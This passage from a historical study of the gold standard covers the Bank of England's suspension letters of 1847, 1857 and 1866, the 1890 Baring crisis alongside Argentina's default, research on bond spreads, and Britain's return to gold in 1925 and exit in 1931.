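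The Bank's obvious remedy was to move £2 million of securities into the Issue Department in return for £2 million of new notes, which would raise the reserve to £3.55 million but break the law. It would also make the promise to pay gold slightly less secure. On 23 October gold and silver covered 39 percent of the notes in public hands, and the proportion would have fallen to 35 percent if all the new notes had reached the public.

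### The letter of October 1847

After poor harvests, Britain spent £33.6 million on foreign corn in fifteen months, while railway building absorbed some £50 million more. The price of corn then halved between May and September 1847, and merchants who had bought at the peak price began to fail. In October the Royal Bank of Liverpool closed, having lent £500,000 of its £600,000 capital to a single firm. People hoarded banknotes. Charles Wood, the chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister), later described these weeks to the House of Commons in a speech printed in *Commercial Distress*, part of Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

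Merchants had been asking for relief for weeks. Wood turned away a group from Liverpool on 20 October, according to a critic speaking ten years later in Hansard's *Bank Issues Indemnity Bill*. When a deputation proposed issuing £5 million of extra notes, as in 1825, the prime minister, Lord John Russell, replied that such an issue had been lawful then, according to The Spectator. The Bank's Governors told Wood that they could stay within the law, but only by tightening credit to merchants further. City men told him that they hardly needed more notes but had to know that they could get them, and would pay 10 or 12 percent for that assurance. By Saturday 23 October, news of failing country banks had persuaded Wood to grant relief.

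Russell and Wood wrote to the Bank on Monday the 25th, in a letter that Papers Past's *The Suspension of the Bank Charter* reprints in full. They recommended that it lend more, at no less than 8 percent. If the extra lending took the Bank over the limit, they would ask Parliament for a bill of indemnity, which would excuse those who had broken the Act. Any extra profit was to go to the public, and the Bank was to bring its notes back within the limit as soon as possible. They insisted on preserving convertibility.

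Wood had considered capping the extra notes at £2 million or £3 million, but decided against it because frightened people would have rushed to secure a share of any fixed amount, and the panic would have returned once it was gone. A high interest rate discouraged people who did not need the money and drew gold from abroad, where rates stood at about 7 percent. With the Bank's agreement, he added the clause on profits to protect the Bank from suspicion that it was lending for gain.

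The news came out in two stages, which helps to show that the letter calmed the market. The Bank first announced only that it would lend at 8 percent, and government bonds lost the gains they had just made. The Spectator reported that investors grasped the whole measure that afternoon, when *The Times* printed the letter. Consols then rose from 80 to 83. The public took less than £400,000 in additional notes, and hoarded notes came back to the Bank, some still cut in half from when their owners had sent them into the country. On 30 October the Issue Department had £22.01 million of notes outstanding against £14 million of securities and £8.01 million of bullion, according to the return in The London Gazette, so the Bank had kept within the limit. Ministers still called Parliament early, and the Commons later resolved without a vote that they had been justified.

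### The Bank exceeds the limit in 1857

The 1857 crisis spread from the United States, where banks had stopped paying out coin. British firms in the American trade failed, then two large Scottish banks, and then a London bill broker (a dealer in short-term commercial debts) with £3 million of deposits. The Bank raised its rate from 5.5 percent in July to 10 percent on 9 November. Two days later the Banking Department had only £957,000 of notes left against £12.9 million of private deposits, a much thinner reserve than in 1847. The Bank as a whole still held £7.2 million of bullion.

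The government sent its second letter on 12 November. According to Hansard, the chancellor told the Commons that neither the merchants nor the Bank had pressed for it. The directors had told him that they would obey the law or act on any advice ministers gave. He argued that without the letter they would have had to stop lending altogether.

This time the Bank broke the limit at once. It moved £1 million of notes to the Banking Department that day and another £1 million the next. Much of this stayed in the reserve. The excess in public hands peaked at £928,000 on 20 November and was gone by 1 December. The Bank disclosed the breach in The London Gazette, where its return for 9 December carries a note that £2 million of its issue was made under the letter.

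Parliament met early again and this time had to pass an indemnity, which also let the Bank exceed the limit for some weeks longer in case the panic returned. According to Hansard, one member complained that the House was excusing a breach of the law on "very slender evidence", which consisted of the chancellor's speech and some correspondence. He had a point, since the people who authorised the breach also supplied the case for it. But the Bank published its balance sheet every week, so anyone could see that the reserve had nearly gone.

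### The letter of 1866 and the borrowed notes

Overend, Gurney & Company, the largest of the bill brokers, closed on 10 May 1866 with £18.7 million of liabilities. The Bank had refused to save it after bankers who examined its books for the Bank found the business rotten. On the night of 11 May the chancellor, William Gladstone, told the Commons that the Bank had lent more than £4 million to others that day and that its reserve had fallen from nearly £6 million to about £3 million (Hansard). He announced a third letter on much the same terms as before, with a minimum rate of 10 percent. Parliament was already sitting, so he did not need to recall it.

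Accounts differ over who asked for this letter. John Lewis, in *Unto us a lender of last resort is born*, attributes the request to the Bank's Governors. Schneider (2021), in *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis*, finds from Gladstone's papers that private and joint-stock bankers pressed him for it, while the Governors wrote on 11 May that they saw no need to break the Act. The Governors' own statement is better evidence than Lewis's account.

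The Bank never exceeded the limit in 1866, but only because it borrowed notes overnight from other banks. Every afternoon from 15 May to 6 June, it asked the London and Westminster Bank for any notes that bank could spare, and it returned them the next morning. These loans ranged from £80,000 to £200,000, and other banks seem to have lent notes too. On 31 May the Banking Department reported only £415,410 of notes, some of which it had probably borrowed for the night.

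Schneider attributes this to the clause on profits, under which the Bank would have owed the Treasury whatever it earned on notes issued beyond the limit. By staying within the limit, the Bank kept all its earnings. It held its rate at 10 percent for 95 days, compared with 27 days at 8 percent in 1847, and its profits for the half-year to August 1866 were 38 percent higher than a year earlier. The clause therefore restrained the Bank from using its permission to exceed the limit, but left it free to profit from the panic. In *The Bank of England as lender of last resort*, Anson, Bholat and colleagues (2017) found from the Bank's daily ledgers that its shareholders gained from its emergency lending. Huang and Thomas found no evidence that the Treasury ever received a share, although strictly it was owed one only for 1857.

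### Why the Act had no escape clause

Peel and his allies deliberately left the exception out. London bankers had asked for a clause allowing suspension in a crisis. Samuel Jones Loyd, a banker and one of the Act's leading advocates, replied that such a clause would destroy the measure, because the limit mattered only when money was tight, which was when everyone would ask for relief. For emergencies that no law could define, he relied on the judgement of those in office, who would answer to Parliament afterwards.

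Peel took the same position when he defended the 1847 letter from the opposition benches. According to Hansard, he admitted that the Act had failed in one of its aims, making the Bank tighten credit early enough to avoid a panic. But he denied that the letter discredited the Act or proved the need for a written power to relax it. A panic "cannot be reasoned with", he said, and ministers had to use their own discretion in responding to it. He also approved of their delay, since merchants who heard early that relief was coming would have done less to save themselves. He thought the government was right to set the interest rate, because the Bank would have sympathised too much with the people asking for loans.

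Peel had expected that the limit might have to be broken. William Cotton, the Bank's Governor in 1844, testified that he and Peel had discussed this while Peel was preparing the bill. Peel had told him that if a crisis required someone to assume a grave responsibility, "I dare say men will be found willing to assume such a responsibility." So at least the people who wrote the Act understood from the start that it had an escape clause, and after 1847 everyone did. In 1857 the chancellor cited the 1847 letter as a precedent and argued that the case was now stronger because the reserve was lower.

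A panic was harder to verify than a war, which people could see for themselves. The unwritten clause made up for this by putting ministers at risk, since they had to act first and then seek Parliament's approval, which they might not get. The drawbacks were delay and some arbitrariness. The Liverpool merchants whom Wood refused on 20 October had much the same case as the bankers he satisfied five days later.

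### Why gold payments continued

In 1797 the only promise the Bank could suspend was to exchange its notes for gold, and the government suspended it when depositors and noteholders ran on the Bank. The 1844 Act added a lesser commitment, a limit on banknotes, which later ministers could break instead. The Bank could then issue more notes to relieve a shortage, and every new note could still be exchanged for gold. The chancellor made this point in 1857 when opponents accused him of debasing the currency.

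Breaking the limit worked partly because gold was not leaving Britain. In both 1847 and 1857, high interest rates had already begun drawing gold back before the government wrote its letter. If people had been hoarding notes at home while foreigners were withdrawing gold, each extra note would have added a claim on a shrinking stock, and breaking the limit might have endangered the gold promise. The situation in 1866 was closer to this, because foreigners distrusted London and even three months of 10 percent interest rates drew in little gold.

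It is harder to judge how close Britain came to abandoning gold. The chancellor in 1857 thought convertibility had never been in danger, and the letters certainly gave more direct help to merchants and banks than to noteholders. But in the 1847 debate, one member wanted the government to repay its £14 million debt to the Bank in paper that could not be exchanged for gold, and another wanted notes payable in gold at a varying price. Peel compared the second idea to the assignats. A longer panic would probably have won such proposals more support.

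### Whether an expected rescue weakens a rule

Thomson Hankey, a former Governor of the Bank, thought that it did. In 1866 Bagehot's *Economist* had treated support for other banks in a panic as the Bank's duty. Hankey called this the "most mischievous doctrine" in banking, because bankers who counted on the Bank would keep too little cash of their own and take bigger risks. The manager of another bank made a similar complaint about the Governors themselves. He thought they drifted towards disaster, confident that the government would step in.

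Bagehot replied that the expectation already existed and that its vagueness made it dangerous. The Bank lent enormous sums in every panic but never promised to, so each time people believed for a moment that it would stop. He wanted it to lend freely on good security and charge a very high rate from early on, so that nobody borrowed "out of idle precaution" without paying for it. The events of 11 May 1866 support his view that expectations matter. That afternoon newspapers wrongly reported that the government had suspended the Act, and the panic eased until people learned that it had not.

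The Bank's reserves only partly support Hankey's view. The reserve was thinner in 1857 than in 1847, as one would expect if the first letter had made the directors careless. But Bagehot observed that they kept a much larger reserve after 1857, and they held £5.8 million when Overend failed. Needing rescue twice seems to have made them more cautious.

The brokers are a better test of Hankey's argument, since they relied on the Bank. In 1858 it stopped lending to them except at set times of the year, so that they would hold more cash. Overend and its allies tried to force a change in April 1860 by withdrawing £1.4 million of notes at once, but the Bank held firm and they returned the notes within a fortnight. John Lewis suggests that holding the extra cash cut Overend's profits and may have pushed it towards the risky lending that ruined it. If so, a measure meant to discourage recklessness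 helped to cause the next panic.

By 1866 the note limit was in practice a contingent rule. It held in ordinary times, but in a panic the Bank could exceed it if it charged a punishing rate of interest. Bankers who expected the letter had little reason to fear the limit, so Loyd was right that an exception would weaken it. Expecting the letter did much less harm to the gold promise, which every letter left in force. Schneider argues that the Bank preferred to keep people guessing, and that this limited the risks others took at its expense. But the uncertainty also had a drawback. A Bank Notes Bill failed in 1873, and twenty years later the writer George Clare was still complaining that nobody could tell whether relief would come before the reserve ran out.

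## The Baring crisis of 1890: why Britain held and Argentina did not

In November 1890 Baring Brothers, one of the largest merchant banks in London, nearly failed because it held Argentine securities that nobody would buy. Merchant banks financed trade and sold new bonds to investors, and Barings had been the leading seller of Argentine ones. The Bank of England organised a rescue and kept paying gold for its notes. Argentina defaulted on its foreign debt, stayed off gold for another nine years and returned at a lower parity. The same collapse struck Britain as a lender and Argentina as a borrower, so it can be used to test explanations of why the core countries kept their promise to pay gold before 1914 while much of the periphery did not.

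### Argentina before the crisis

Argentina began paying gold for its paper money in 1867 and suspended in May 1876, after several years of unrest and rising deficits. The paper peso had regained its full gold value by 1881, but an attempt to resume gold payments that year failed, and they did not restart until 1883. The government suspended again in January 1885, during a financial crisis in Europe and after a period of heavy spending. Bordo and Schwartz blame both suspensions partly on the government's own budgets, so neither fit the escape clause well.

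Leaving gold did not keep lenders away for long. In Bordo and Schwartz's annual figures, the amount investors paid for new Argentine securities in London dwindled after 1876 and dipped after 1885, but rose steeply from 1886 to 1889, while the peso was still inconvertible. Investors seem to have cared more about the country's land and railways than about its currency. According to White's *Rescuing a SIFI, Halting a Panic* (2016), Barings helped to channel £140 million into Argentina between 1885 and 1890.

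The government still said that it would return to the old parity of one paper peso to one gold peso, and banks gambled on this by borrowing gold abroad and lending paper pesos at home (della Paolera and Taylor 2001, *A Monetary and Financial Wreck*). At the rate of late 1889, a bank that borrowed 100 gold pesos could lend 233 paper ones. Its borrowers would owe it the equivalent of 233 gold pesos if the peso returned to par, but only 58 if the peso fell to its level of autumn 1891. A promise to restore the old parity was dangerous when the government could not keep it, because it encouraged banks to take on debts they could repay only if the peso returned to par.

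### Three runs in Buenos Aires

Argentina's two main banks, the Banco Nacional and the Banco de la Provincia of Buenos Aires province, belonged to the state and lent heavily to it. In 1889 the Banco de la Provincia held cash worth 5.8 percent of its deposits, while private banks averaged 34 percent. Its managers assumed that the government would rescue it.

Early in 1890 Barings failed to sell all of a 25 million gold peso loan for the Buenos Aires waterworks. Depositors took this as a sign that foreign money was running out, and in one quarter they withdrew 11.7 million pesos from the Banco de la Provincia, more than all the cash it held. The government printed notes to pay them, and the peso fell. The finance minister, Francisco Uriburu, wanted to raise trade taxes by 15 percent and collect half of the import duties in hard currency, but his colleagues would not back him and he resigned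 in July. Around the same time the Banco Nacional told Barings that it would stop payments on the national foreign debt.

The Bank of England, the Bank of France and the German Reichsbank offered Argentina an emergency loan if it took on no new loans for ten years, printed no more paper money and cut its spending. The government could have accepted, closed the state banks and resumed payments abroad. President Miguel Juárez Celman chose to keep the banks open and let the foreign debt go unpaid. Congress opposed him, and he resigned on 6 August. There was also an armed uprising that year.

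His successor, Carlos Pellegrini, at first printed money too. Interest on the debt took 40 percent of the government's revenue in 1890, and each fall in the peso made foreign debts harder to service. A payment of 1 million gold pesos cost 2.33 million paper pesos at the end of 1889 and 4.03 million in the third quarter of 1891. In January 1891 London creditors lent Argentina the money to pay its interest, on condition that it cancel at least 15 million paper pesos a year for three years as long as the premium on gold, then about 250 percent, exceeded 50 percent.

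The government could no longer print money to save the banks, and depositors ran on them a third time. An "Internal Patriotic Loan" of 100 million pesos raised less than 30 million in cash, and both state banks closed at the end of April 1891. An Argentine cartoon that month showed an Englishman with a bag of sterling overseeing a bonfire of the banks.

Argentines argued over whether the government should have let the banks fail. José Terry, who wrote about the crisis in 1893, accused it of putting foreign creditors ahead of depositors. The economist John Williams later blamed fraud and reckless lending, and thought the closures were welcome. The accounts of the Banco de la Provincia are consistent with both views. In 1890 its sound assets exceeded its deposits by 8 million pesos, so a lender with gold might have saved it. By the end of 1891 its sound assets were 11.4 million pesos less than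 its deposits. The price of rural land, on which it had lent freely, had dropped by three-quarters relative to other prices since 1888.

### The rescue in London

Barings had quietly borrowed £15.7 million by the end of October 1890. Its assets came to about £20 million, but £8.3 million of these were Argentine securities it could not sell. A 50% fall in their value would have used up the firm's £4 million of capital. On Saturday 8 November two Barings partners met William Lidderdale, the Governor of the Bank of England.

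On the Monday the chancellor, George Goschen, refused to use public money to save an insolvent firm, but he offered Lidderdale a letter like those of 1847, 1857 and 1866, which would let the Bank exceed its note limit. Lidderdale declined because he feared that the announcement would start a run on the banks and the pound at the same time. Foreigners selling pounds would want gold, not extra notes. The Bank's gold had already fallen to £10.8 million, and Barings might need £8 million or £9 million. If all of that had gone, the Bank would have had £2 million or £3 million left.

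Lidderdale asked Goschen to approach Nathaniel Rothschild, whose cousin in Paris could speak to the Bank of France. The French supplied £3 million of gold in exchange for British Treasury bills, and Russia supplied another £1.5 million. With this gold the Bank could lend to Barings and still hold £6 million or £7 million.

Meanwhile money was becoming hard to raise. Bank of England loans increased sixfold between 7 and 14 November, and Lloyds Bank could not find a buyer for £500,000 of consols. On Saturday the 15th the Bank announced that it would advance £7.5 million to Barings and that a group of banks would share any loss. This guarantee, first reported at £10 million, eventually reached £17.1 million. Some of the largest contributions to it came from the banks whose careless lending had let Barings grow.

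White traces the model for this plan to the Bank of France's 1889 rescue of the Comptoir d'Escompte, a bank that had backed a failed attempt to corner the copper market. The Bank of France lent 140 million francs, made other banks cover the first 40 million of losses and imposed heavy penalties on the directors. Alphonse de Rothschild wrote from Paris on 14 November 1890 that Barings was in exactly the same position. A reader commenting on White's article, citing John Clapham's history of the Bank of England, objects that White makes the Bank of England sound too generous, since it refused to lend until other banks had promised to cover its losses.

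Barings' partners paid for most of the damage. They had unlimited liability, so the plan required them to sell their investments, their houses and the contents. The Bank managed the bad assets for four years while a new company took over the sound business, and the guarantors never had to pay. White thinks these penalties made other bankers more careful, since no major British bank failed between then and 1914. But London had no second shock of this size in those years, so the record is weak evidence of what restrained them.

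### Argentina returns at a lower parity

From 1891 the Argentine government cut its spending and tried to return the peso to its old parity, but gave up because prices had risen so far that forcing them back down would have ruined debtors and caused a deep recession. Julio Roca, who favoured gold, won the presidency in 1898, and Argentina resumed gold payments on 31 October 1899 at a devalued rate. A new conversion office tied the supply of notes closely to gold, and the system lasted until war broke out in 1914.

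This return broke the original promise under the contingent rule, but lenders still rewarded it. In *Sovereign Risk, Credibility and the Gold Standard*, Obstfeld and Taylor (2003) found that the gap between yields on Argentine bonds payable in gold and yields on British consols narrowed by nearly 2 percentage points between Roca's election and the end of 1902. These bondholders lost nothing by the devaluation, because Argentina owed them gold whatever the peso was worth. Default was a much greater threat to them, and it was less likely after eight years of austerity.

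### Did gold make borrowing cheaper?

Governments may have kept their gold promises because lenders charged them less for doing so. Bordo and Rockoff (1995), in *The Gold Standard as a 'Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval'*, tested this by comparing the bond yields of nine borrowing countries with Britain's between 1870 and 1914. After allowing for each country's economic policies and for movements in world interest rates, they found that the spread over British yields on bonds payable in gold was about 40 basis points (0.4 percentage points) smaller when the country was on gold. On a debt of £10 million, that would save about £40,000 a year.

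Obstfeld and Taylor repeated the test with more than twenty countries. Their equation is

SPREADᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢ · SPREAD_W,ₜ + γ · Xᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

SPREADᵢₜ is the gap between country i's yield and the British yield in year t, αᵢ captures whatever is constant about the country, SPREAD_W,ₜ is the world average spread, and uᵢₜ is the error. Xᵢₜ holds the other influences, including a variable that is 1 when the country is on gold and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient in γ measures the effect of gold.

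For Bordo and Rockoff's countries, the gain from gold was 30 basis points. It fell to 20 in the larger sample of 892 yearly observations, and to 14 after allowing for default. Adding public debt and inflation, which were available for only 563 observations, raised it to between 26 and 28. An earlier draft, Obstfeld and Taylor (2002), put it at 40 to 60. The sign is consistent, but the size depends a good deal on the countries and methods chosen. Default had a much larger effect, adding about 165 basis points in the larger sample.

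Obstfeld and Taylor warn that their figures do not isolate the effect of gold. Governments chose when to join, usually when their budgets and exports were healthy, which would have pleased lenders anyway. The equation allows for some of these differences but cannot allow for unrecorded ones, such as bankers' trust in a new president. It measures the average advantage of countries that were in a position to adopt gold.

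Alquist and Chabot (2010), in *Did Adhering to the Gold Standard Reduce the Cost of Capital?*, doubt that it did. They point out that earlier researchers usually chose one bond to represent each country, although bonds differed in when and how the borrower could repay them, which alone could change the yield. Using over 55,000 monthly returns on the government bonds regularly quoted in London between 1870 and 1907, they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the bonds of every country off gold and selling short (betting against) those of every country on it. If lenders had demanded extra reward to hold the bonds of countries off gold, this strategy would have made money after adjustment for risk. They found no evidence that it did.

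The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose lenders charged countries off gold an extra 0.3 percent a year because they expected to lose about that much to defaults. Yields would differ, as Obstfeld and Taylor found, but average returns after defaults would be equal, as Alquist and Chabot found. Gold status may then have helped lenders judge the risk, but they would not have been punishing countries for leaving gold as such. Alquist and Chabot observe that punishment would have required investors to act together and pass up profitable bonds.

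These studies use Britain as the standard of comparison, so they cannot show directly why it kept its promise. Obstfeld and Taylor also had to leave France and Germany out of their figures for these years because both borrowed in their own currencies. The evidence on cheaper borrowing therefore comes almost entirely from the periphery. Cheaper borrowing may explain why governments there wanted to join the gold standard, but it does not explain why Argentina could borrow so much between 1886 and 1889 without paying gold.

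### The devaluation that markets still expected

Yields on bonds payable in gold reflect investors' fear of default but not of devaluation. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2009), in *Are Hard Pegs Ever Credible in Emerging Markets?*, measured fear of devaluation with short-term commercial bills, which paid in local currency. If nobody expected a country to leave gold, a safe bill there should have paid about the same interest as one in London. A higher rate would compensate investors for the chance of a devaluation.

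Mitchener and Weidenmier gathered roughly 250,000 interest rates for 21 countries from 1870 to 1913. In the five years after France joined the gold standard, its rate was 9 basis points below London's, while Germany's was 10 above. The gap was about 30 basis points for Belgium and the Netherlands, more than 200 for the United States, more than 400 for Argentina and Japan, and at least 285 on average across the periphery. That average is at least 220 in the published version, *Was the Classical Gold Standard Credible on the Periphery?* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2015).

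To turn a gap into an expected devaluation, they used

i − i_UK = p × d

where i and i_UK are the two interest rates, p is the yearly probability of a devaluation and d its size. If p is 10 percent, roughly how often global financial crises happened in this period, a gap of 2.2 percentage points implies that investors expected a devaluation of 22 percent. If p is 25 percent, it implies about 9 percent. The interest rates give only the product of p and d, so the size of the expected fall depends on the probability that the researcher assumes.

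The method also assumes that the bills carried no risk of default and that investors were indifferent to risk. The first assumption looks doubtful for some countries. Denmark, Norway and Sweden had gaps above 140 basis points, yet none left gold before 1914. Investors may have feared a departure from gold that never happened, or the rates may have included extra interest for default risk and thin markets. Mitchener and Weidenmier acknowledge that this could be true of the American figure.

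Their second test avoids most of this difficulty by comparing two bonds from the same government, one payable in gold and the other in local money. The difference in yield averaged 415 basis points across nine borrowers in the five years after they joined. But some of the bonds had lottery provisions that make their yields hard to compare. After Chile left gold in 1898, its currency lost about 28 percent over the next year, almost exactly the fall that the bill rates had implied.

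A country on the periphery could gain a little from joining gold because lenders thought it less likely to default, even though investors still thought its currency likely to fall. Investors demanded almost no extra interest for that currency risk in France and Germany, probably because they believed those countries' promises to stay on gold. The interest rates don't show whether this trust came from the countries' past conduct or their strong economies.

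### Central banks that helped each other

Barry Eichengreen, whose argument Bordo and Schwartz report, gives some of the credit to central banks, which lent to one another in crises such as those of 1890 and 1907. This lending may also have influenced private investors. A dealer who expected the Bank of France to support the pound had reason to buy pounds when they were cheap, and his purchases reduced the need for French gold. Eichengreen blames the collapse of the interwar gold standard partly on the failure of such cooperation.

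The economic historian Marc Flandreau has questioned whether this help was regular enough to explain so many years of stability. The details of 1890 support his doubts. The gold came through a family connection and a hurried request, and no standing agreement obliged the French to send it. According to *The Panic*, a cable report published in New Zealand that November, the French also acted in their own interest, because their government planned to borrow 700 million francs in January and the Bank of France wanted to stop the panic from reaching Paris before then.

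Cooperation made a difference in 1890, since Lidderdale had refused the only alternative on offer. But it also depended on Britain's reputation. The Bank of France exchanged gold for Treasury bills because it trusted the British government to pay them. It trusted Argentina less, and that summer had joined in offering it a loan on terms so strict that the Argentine government turned it down.

### British leadership

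Another explanation gives Britain the central role. London had the main markets for gold, commodities and capital, and many countries kept part of their reserves in pounds. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money came in and other central banks usually had to follow. Statistical work by Alberto Giovannini, cited by Bordo and Schwartz, found that the French and German central banks adapted to conditions abroad while the Bank of England did not. Britain also earned a good deal from its position, so leaving gold would have been very costly.

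This helps to explain why Britain wanted to stay on gold, but it fits the events of 1890 less well. If the Bank could have attracted all the gold it needed by raising its rate, Lidderdale would not have had to borrow from Paris and St Petersburg. Higher rates took time to work, and Barings' creditors might not have waited. Britain led the system with a small reserve and needed the larger reserves of others in an emergency.

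### Who bore the cost

Defending gold sometimes meant high interest rates and unemployment. Eichengreen and others argue that governments before 1914 could accept this because the people who lost their jobs had little political power. Obstfeld and Taylor link the weakness of the gold standard after the war to the rise of working-class parties.

The argument fits Britain in 1819 better than in 1890, when a majority of British men could vote, though organised labour had little weight in Parliament. The Baring rescue was also a weak test of it, since the partners bore most of the loss. The United States and Australia had wide electorates for the time, at least among white men, yet both kept paying gold through severe banking crises in the 1890s.

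A narrow electorate protected the commitment to gold only where the people with power were creditors. Political power was more concentrated in Argentina than in Britain, but Argentina still left gold. Its exporters sold their crops for gold and paid their workers in paper, so they gained when the paper lost value. Brazil returned to gold in 1906, at a new parity, to stop its currency from rising and hurting coffee and rubber exporters.

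### Easier conditions in the core

Perhaps the core countries kept their promise mainly because they had an easier time. Officer describes countries on the periphery as "acted on, rather than actors". Most of them sold a few commodities at prices set abroad, and the prices of their exports relative to their imports varied about two and a half times as much as in the core. *Pegxit Pressure* (Mitchener and Pina, 2016) found that a fall in export prices reduced government revenue and raised the currency risk that investors priced in. This is stronger evidence of cause than the studies of borrowing costs offer, because a country could choose when to join gold but could seldom control world prices.

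Dependence on foreign loans made matters worse, because the lending stopped when trouble came. Britain, as a lender, could raise interest rates and bring its money home. Portugal paid gold from 1854 to 1891 despite almost constant trade deficits, which it covered with loans, earnings on foreign investments and money sent home by emigrants in Brazil. In 1891, the year after the Baring rescue, it could no longer borrow abroad, and it suspended gold payments until after the First World War.

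Bordo and Schwartz found that core countries had lower inflation and smaller deficits than peripheral countries, but they concede that these conditions may have helped countries stay on gold as well as resulted from it. Conditions also improved for nearly everyone after the mid-1890s. New gold supplies raised prices, which made debts easier to repay, and Argentina returned to gold during this upswing.

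Conditions do not explain everything, because Australia and Canada also exported commodities and borrowed in London, and neither suspended before the war. Membership of the British Empire may have reassured their lenders, although Obstfeld and Taylor found no statistically reliable discount in the interest rates of Empire members. Argentina had also weakened itself, because its state banks lent to the government and the government printed money to save them. The fall in land prices and the end of foreign lending would have hurt Argentina in any case, but these arrangements turned a bad year into a default and the closure of two banks. British banks had also lent carelessly to Barings, but in 1890 the Bank of England could make them and the Barings partners cover the loss without having to print notes.

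## The return to gold after 1914 and Britain's departure in 1931

Lenders had always accepted war as a reason to suspend convertibility, and in August 1914 nearly all the gold standard countries had that reason at once. Officer describes a run on the pound, which Britain met by postponing payments at home and abroad. Parliament never formally suspended convertibility, but it effectively ended when officials pressed bankers and bullion dealers not to export gold and the Bank of England took over all gold imports. Most other countries did something similar in 1914 or 1915, and the United States followed in 1917. The escape clause allowed all of this, provided that each country later returned to gold at the old parity. The core countries had done so after earlier wars, but after this one only some of them did.

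### Unequal returns

The United States lifted its ban on gold exports in 1919 and kept its old parity. Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Canada, Japan and several others also returned at their pre-war rates, though some took years to do it. France, Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Greece returned at much lower gold values. Hyperinflation had destroyed the currencies of Germany, Austria and Hungary, which introduced new ones. France fixed its exchange rate in 1926 and resumed gold payments in 1928, when a pound cost about 124 francs, compared with about 25 before the war. The franc had kept roughly a fifth of its gold value, so someone who had lent the French state 1,000 francs in 1913 was now owed the equivalent of about 200 pre-war francs.

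Britain kept its commitment to return to gold at the prewar exchange rate. According to *Currency Crisis and Unemployment* (Eichengreen and Jeanne, 2000), it spent the five years from 1920 forcing down the prices that the war had raised. Investors knew that the law suspending the gold standard would expire in 1925 and that renewing it would embarrass the government, so they bought pounds in anticipation of the return. This raised the exchange rate before wages and prices had fallen to match. In April 1925 Winston Churchill, then chancellor, restored the old rate of $4.86.

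John Maynard Keynes calculated that the exchange rate of $4.86 overvalued the pound by 10 to 15 percent. Later estimates are mostly between 5 and 10 percent, and a few historians doubt that the pound was much overvalued. If the pound was overvalued by 10 percent, British goods worth £100 cost an American $486, while similar goods from elsewhere cost about $442. British costs had to fall to close the gap. Keynes argued that tight credit could lower wages only "by the deliberate intensification of unemployment".

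Many accounts treat Britain's 1925 decision to return to gold at the prewar parity as inevitable, partly because it had returned at the old parity in 1821. Morrison, in *England's cross of gold*, argues that the decision was the outcome of a struggle within the London elite, in which Churchill promised to restore the country's greatness and Keynes warned of disaster. Britain had now followed the contingent rule without exception, and investors gave it some credit for that for six years. Officer finds that, on monthly averages, the pound-dollar exchange rate stayed within the limits set by the cost of shipping gold until the end of August 1931.

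### Why the restored system was weaker

From 1925 the Bank of England sold gold only in bars of 400 ounces, worth about £1,700, and no longer paid out gold coin. Ordinary savers could therefore no longer rush to exchange their notes for gold, as the Newcastle farmers had in 1797. Banks and foreign holders of pounds still could, and there were more foreign holders than before.

Many countries now kept their reserves partly or wholly in pounds or dollars instead of gold. This saved gold, but foreign central banks could all claim the same gold at once. By 1928 Britain owed 77 percent of the world's official foreign-currency reserves, up from 47 percent in 1913, and held only 7 percent of the world's official gold. The United States held 37 percent. The Bank of England's gold and dollars covered about a third of what London owed to foreign official holders at short notice. That ratio was no worse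 than in 1913, but Britain's creditors had changed. The Bank of France, which had held almost no foreign currency before the war, held more than half of its reserves that way in 1928. The French resented a system built around the pound and wanted gold to make Paris a leading financial centre. When the Bank of France began converting its pounds into gold in 1927, it set off a minor crisis in London.

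Much of London's foreign lending was to borrowers in weak countries such as Germany. War debts added to this problem. Germany owed reparations to Britain and France, which owed money to the United States, so a German default would reduce the income Britain needed to pay its own debts.

Politics had changed too. Parliament gave the vote to all men and to most women over 30 in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. The Labour Party formed its first government in 1924 and its second in 1929. Unemployment among insured workers was mostly between 9 and 12 percent in the later 1920s, and rose above 20 percent after the Depression began. Eichengreen and Jeanne point out that people began to see unemployment as a national problem, rather than a personal failing, only in the 1880s. Otto Niemeyer, a Treasury official, recalled that before the war the Treasury had taken no more interest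 in Bank Rate than in "the colour which the Bank painted its front door". But in 1919 the chancellor vetoed a rise in Bank Rate, and the Bank faced public criticism each time it raised the rate in the early 1920s.

Bordo and Schwartz conclude that governments between the wars often put other political aims before convertibility. Investors who saw this had less reason to buy a weak currency in the hope that its central bank would defend it.

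### May to September 1931

In May 1931 the Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, failed. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from banks in Hungary and Germany, and both countries lost gold and foreign currency. On 13 July the failure of the Darmstädter Bank, one of Germany's largest, became public, and the Bank of England began to lose gold. That day British newspapers also printed the findings of the Macmillan Committee, an official inquiry into finance, including an alarming estimate of London's short-term debts to foreigners.

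On 15 July, after a two-day bank holiday, Germany banned most payments abroad. The ban froze about £70 million that Germans owed to British banks, and the pound fell sharply. The Bank of England lost more than £50 million of gold and foreign currency in two and a half weeks. It raised Bank Rate from 2.5 to 3.5 percent on 23 July and to 4.5 percent a week later, but no higher.

At the end of July the May Committee, which the government had appointed to review its spending, forecast a budget deficit of £120 million. It recommended £24 million of new taxes and nearly £100 million of cuts, including £67 million from support for the unemployed. Montagu Norman, the Governor of the Bank, then collapsed from strain, and his deputy, Ernest Harvey, took charge. The French and the Americans each provided a credit of £25 million. On 5 August the Bank briefly stopped supporting the pound and allowed gold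 to flow out. Dealers assumed it had used up the credits and nearly panicked. The lenders protested, and the Bank resumed its support the next day.

Ramsay MacDonald's Labour cabinet spent August arguing about the cuts. On the 21st it agreed to cut £56 million, including £22 million from unemployment support. The Bank called this "wholly unsatisfactory" and told MacDonald and the opposition leaders that its reserves would last only a few more days. The warning reached the newspapers, and the Bank lost nearly £12 million in a day, its largest loss so far. MacDonald asked American bankers whether deeper cuts would secure a loan, but they would not commit. The cabinet broke up, and on 24 August MacDonald formed a "National Government" with the Conservatives and Liberals, while most Labour members of Parliament went into opposition.

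France and the United States supplied further credits at the end of August. On 10 September the chancellor, Philip Snowden, introduced an emergency budget. Unemployed workers marched, teachers and judges objected to pay cuts, and sailors in the Atlantic Fleet refused orders, which the press reported as a mutiny. By 17 September the Bank had spent more than half of the new credits, and on Friday the 18th it had its worst day yet. That night Harvey told the prime minister that the Bank could not support the pound when markets reopened on Monday. Parliament passed the Gold Standard (Amendment) Act on 21 September.

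### A suspension in law and an exit in fact

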